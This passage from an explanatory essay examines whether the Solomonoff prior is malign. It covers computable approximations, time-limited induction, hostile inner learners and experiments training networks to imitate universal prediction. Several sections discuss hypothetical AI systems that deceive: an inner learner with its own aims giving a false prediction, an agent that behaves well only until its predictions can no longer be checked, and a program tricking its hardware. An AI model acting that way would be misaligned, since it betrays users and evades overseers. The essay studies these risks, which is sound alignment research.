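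Critics object that the Solomonoff prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders reply to the first objection that the priors of different machines eventually make the same predictions, and to the second that people can use a computable approximation. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because the predictions of two computable approximations may never converge.

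For any two exact Solomonoff priors, each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so anything with zero probability under one also has zero probability under the other. A standard theorem then implies that their predictions almost surely converge as both are updated on more of the same data.

Putnam's argument shows that a computable approximation gives zero probability to some infinite sequence that a program can print. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Neth cites Nielsen and Stewart's 2018 proof that if one prior allows something that another rules out, the first must give some probability to the same evidence driving the two towards total disagreement.

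Two crude predictors show how this can happen. The first gives equal weight to a fair coin and to a program that prints ones forever, while the second gives all its weight to the fair coin. After 20 ones in a row, the first assigns a probability of about 99.9999 per cent to the ones never stopping. The second still assigns a probability of 2^-1000 to 1,000 more ones, and further ones widen the gap between the two predictors.

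Accepting only approximations that rule out the same things would require them all to exclude some of the same computable sequences, and the Solomonoff prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. A defender might say that an agent's real beliefs follow the exact prior and that the approximation is only a tool for calculating them, but Neth doubts that a physical machine can have uncomputable beliefs. Sterkenburg also questions whether Solomonoff induction can serve as an ideal for machine learning.

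Whether an approximation is malign therefore depends on which programs it includes and how it weighs them. More data may never remove the differences between approximations.

### Induction with a time limit

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposed an approximation that is simple enough to analyse. It gives equal weight to all programs of some fixed length that finish within a time limit, then updates on the data as usual. The commenter thought this scheme behaves sanely.

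Equal weights still favour simplicity, for the reason Rathmanner and Hutter gave when counting long strings. The bits a short program doesn't need can take any value, so more programs on the list produce its output than produce the output of a longer program.

A weaker form of the log-loss bound still holds. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves that the scheme's total loss exceeds that of any program on the list by at most the length of that program's shortest version. The proof doesn't assume that future data resemble past data, so the bound would cover an image classifier trained on pictures of animals outdoors and then given pictures taken indoors.

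The bound is useful only if some fast program predicts well. Bushnaq grants that some problems have no such program, and says he doesn't know why so many real problems do. In *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, Zimmermann and Cremers show that a computable method can learn a sequence if some function stays above the running time of the process that generates the sequence, and the method's axioms prove that this function has a value for every input.

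A time limit removes the civilisations in Christiano's original argument. In the earlier comparison of running times, a limit of 10^20 steps would leave only the local model.

A critic in the same discussion pointed out that such a limit would usually also exclude our own universe. The scheme's hypotheses would then not be scientific theories in the usual sense, and the scheme would work only by searching a vast number of programs for one that fits. The proposer didn't mind, since most science outside particle physics consists of finding better approximations. The critic replied that people judge the theory of evolution by its own complexity, without counting the approximations they use to work out its consequences.

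### A learner inside the predictor

The critic mainly worried that the search might find another learning program with a better prior than the scheme's own. If that program had its own aims, it could betray the user as Christiano's simulated agents do. The proposer answered that a learning program that runs a model is almost always longer than the model alone. The critic thought that a description of a moderately complex world could easily be longer than many learning programs.

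These claims concern different cases. Suppose a fixed model of the data takes 10,000 bits and a learning program takes 500. If the learning program has to contain the model, it takes 10,500 bits, so the fixed model is shorter. But the learning program could instead discover the model from the data, making some errors as it learns. The log-loss bound limits the extra loss from these errors to the model's length in the learner's own language. The table assumes the learner incurs this maximum loss.

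| Hypothesis | Program length | Loss while learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Learner with an equally good prior | 500 | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Learner with a better prior | 500 | 9,000 | 9,500 |

With these invented numbers, the learner with a better prior ends up 500 bits ahead of the fixed model. In general, an inner learner wins when its prior saves more bits than its program takes.

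The proposer then appealed to the error bound, but the bound allows a hostile inner learner to make a false prediction. The same was true in the earlier example of a 20-bit lie, which didn't depend on unlimited running time.

However, the inner learner also has to obey the time limit, so it can't try every program the way the scheme does. There are more than 10^15 programs of 50 bits, so a learner limited to 10^15 steps couldn't spend even one step on each. It would need a much more efficient way of finding good models.

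The critic also gave no reason why the winning learner would have aims. A learner that only predicts could fit the data equally well, and the odds between the two would then depend on their lengths, which nobody has estimated. A hostile inner learner therefore remains possible, but nobody in the discussion showed that one is likely.

Even the scheme's proposer wouldn't trust an agent built on it with humanity's future, but didn't expect such an agent to fail soon if its designers added simple protections, such as encrypting its thoughts. Another comment raised the danger that a program might try to trick the hardware running it, which is similar to the physical side effects Kosoy described.

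### What researchers expect of trained networks

Christiano made a similar argument about neural networks in 2020. He thinks training implicitly uses the wrong prior, one that doesn't capture what people believe about the world. An intelligent agent could reason its way to a better prior before seeing any data, for example by considering only worlds that explain why it exists and in which its actions matter. Training might therefore find such an agent and use its predictions, for the same reason that the learner with a better prior wins in the table.

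Christiano saw two dangers. An agent with simple goals may never need to answer the questions on which the network's prior generalises badly, which could give it an advantage over an AI that tries to do what people want. The agent might also predict well only as a means to some unrelated end, and do something catastrophic once nobody could check its predictions. Christiano was unsure how serious these problems would be in practice, but thought there was a reasonable chance they would matter.

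The index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists two forum posts from 2022 with different views of how much the problem matters in practice. Charlie Steiner's is titled "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." In "Prosaic misalignment from the Solomonoff Predictor", Cleo Nardo asked whether the problem could arise within ten years in software running on ordinary chips.

In Nardo's example, Alice asks a language model what a box does. She hopes it will make ice cream, but it would really release hostile creatures. The model might estimate directly how likely the box is to make ice cream, or it might estimate what a machine that simulated every possible world would answer. In the second case, the model could conclude from Christiano's argument that creatures in those simulated worlds would distort the machine's answer, and then give Alice the distorted answer without simulating any creatures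 itself.

Nardo thought that a model could learn from its training data either to answer Alice's question or to predict the machine's answer. If so, a language model could inherit the problem without the computing power to simulate a universe. But predicting the machine's answer is harder, and Nardo offered no evidence that any model does it. If the two methods gave different answers to a question in the training data, training would also favour the one that was right.

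Kosoy's view implies that capable networks could be vulnerable to the problem too. A network could meet all three conditions in her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* without otherwise resembling Solomonoff induction.

Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice but leaves open whether the argument applies to approximations. He also isn't sure whether the question matters for AI alignment. A commenter who had argued that almost any slightly mistaken prior could be exploited came to agree with him about real AI. The commenter expects early superintelligent systems to reason with many rough rules, as people do, and to reject such arguments for the same reasons. These systems would adopt a formal method only after considering malign priors themselves. This is reassuring only if the systems' builders haven't already given them a fixed prior.

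According to another forum discussion, if getting the best possible score on a prediction task requires reasoning with a universal prior, and that prior is malign, then the fault lies in asking for the best prediction. Better training would then bring a network closer to the problem.

### How closely do networks approximate universal induction?

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. They ran randomly generated programs in a language with seven instructions and trained the networks to predict each next symbol of the output. A network that learned this task perfectly would make the same predictions as a computable version of the Solomonoff prior that limits the programs' length, running time and output.

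Grau-Moya and colleagues compared five network designs in three sizes, including transformers, the design behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time. They trained each network on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. Larger networks generally predicted better.

The networks couldn't be compared with Solomonoff induction itself, so they were compared with a loose upper limit on its loss, calculated from the programs that had produced the data. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, but that doesn't show how close they came to Solomonoff induction.

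A separate test used sequences in which the chance of each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. Researchers can calculate the best possible predictions for these sequences, and the largest transformer matched them. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed while the LSTMs still predicted well. Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate at other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues said they couldn't guarantee that the networks shared Solomonoff induction's universality.

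Large language models learn from human writing, which may favour quite different patterns from those that random programs favour. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt might still be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes a stronger claim in its title. The slides discussed in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* present a similar idea, with a warning that they oversimplify it.

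Bushnaq's essay offers one way to make the comparison precise, using a learner that starts with equal belief in every setting of a network's parameters, within some range, and updates on the data. Suppose the settings that closely match some good predictor fill a fraction 2^-500 of the range. The learner's total loss then exceeds that predictor's by at most 500 bits, plus a small allowance for imperfect matches. The fraction plays the same role as program length in Solomonoff induction.

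It isn't known whether programs that are short on a computer also fill a large share of a network's parameter settings. *From SLT to AIT* conjectures that a computer can imitate any network with little extra loss, given enough time and memory, but that many kinds of network can't imitate a computer this well. Bushnaq tried and failed to prove that transformers can if they write out intermediate steps. One obstacle is that a network can't leave its unused parts completely free to vary, so a short program may fill a smaller share of the settings than its length would suggest. Until someone settles this, the bit budgets for simulated agents can't be applied to networks. The theorem also describes an ideal learner, while Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks by adjusting the parameters in small steps.

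Ebtekar and colleagues warn against relying on theorems that networks can represent any function, because simple histograms have the same property. They call for research into how far successful learning methods favour simple programs before seeing any data. They also cite a 2026 experiment that trained a network to approximate the minimum description length principle, which chooses the hypothesis with the shortest total description of itself and the data. Grau-Moya and colleagues mention earlier evidence that untrained networks favour simple functions. This preference would satisfy Kosoy's condition that the reasoner prefer simple explanations.

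No known experiment has shown simulated agents taking over a network's predictions. The 2024 experiment couldn't have shown this, because its programs ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, far too little for a civilisation to develop. Its success shows only that networks can learn to predict the output of many small programs.

Low average error also wouldn't show whether trained networks inherit the problem. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that even with abundant training data, networks only approximate the ideal because of their limited size and imperfect training. It studies their worst-case errors for each environment and the effects of learning from a finite number of sequences.

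A network could match Solomonoff induction almost perfectly on average and still do much worse in rare environments. Suppose its loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by an average of only a thousandth of a bit per sequence. In an environment that supplies one in a million of the training sequences, the average excess could still be about 1,000 bits per sequence. The network could therefore ignore simulated agents that the ideal predictor would weight heavily. It could also make disastrous errors in rare situations where the ideal predictor would be right.
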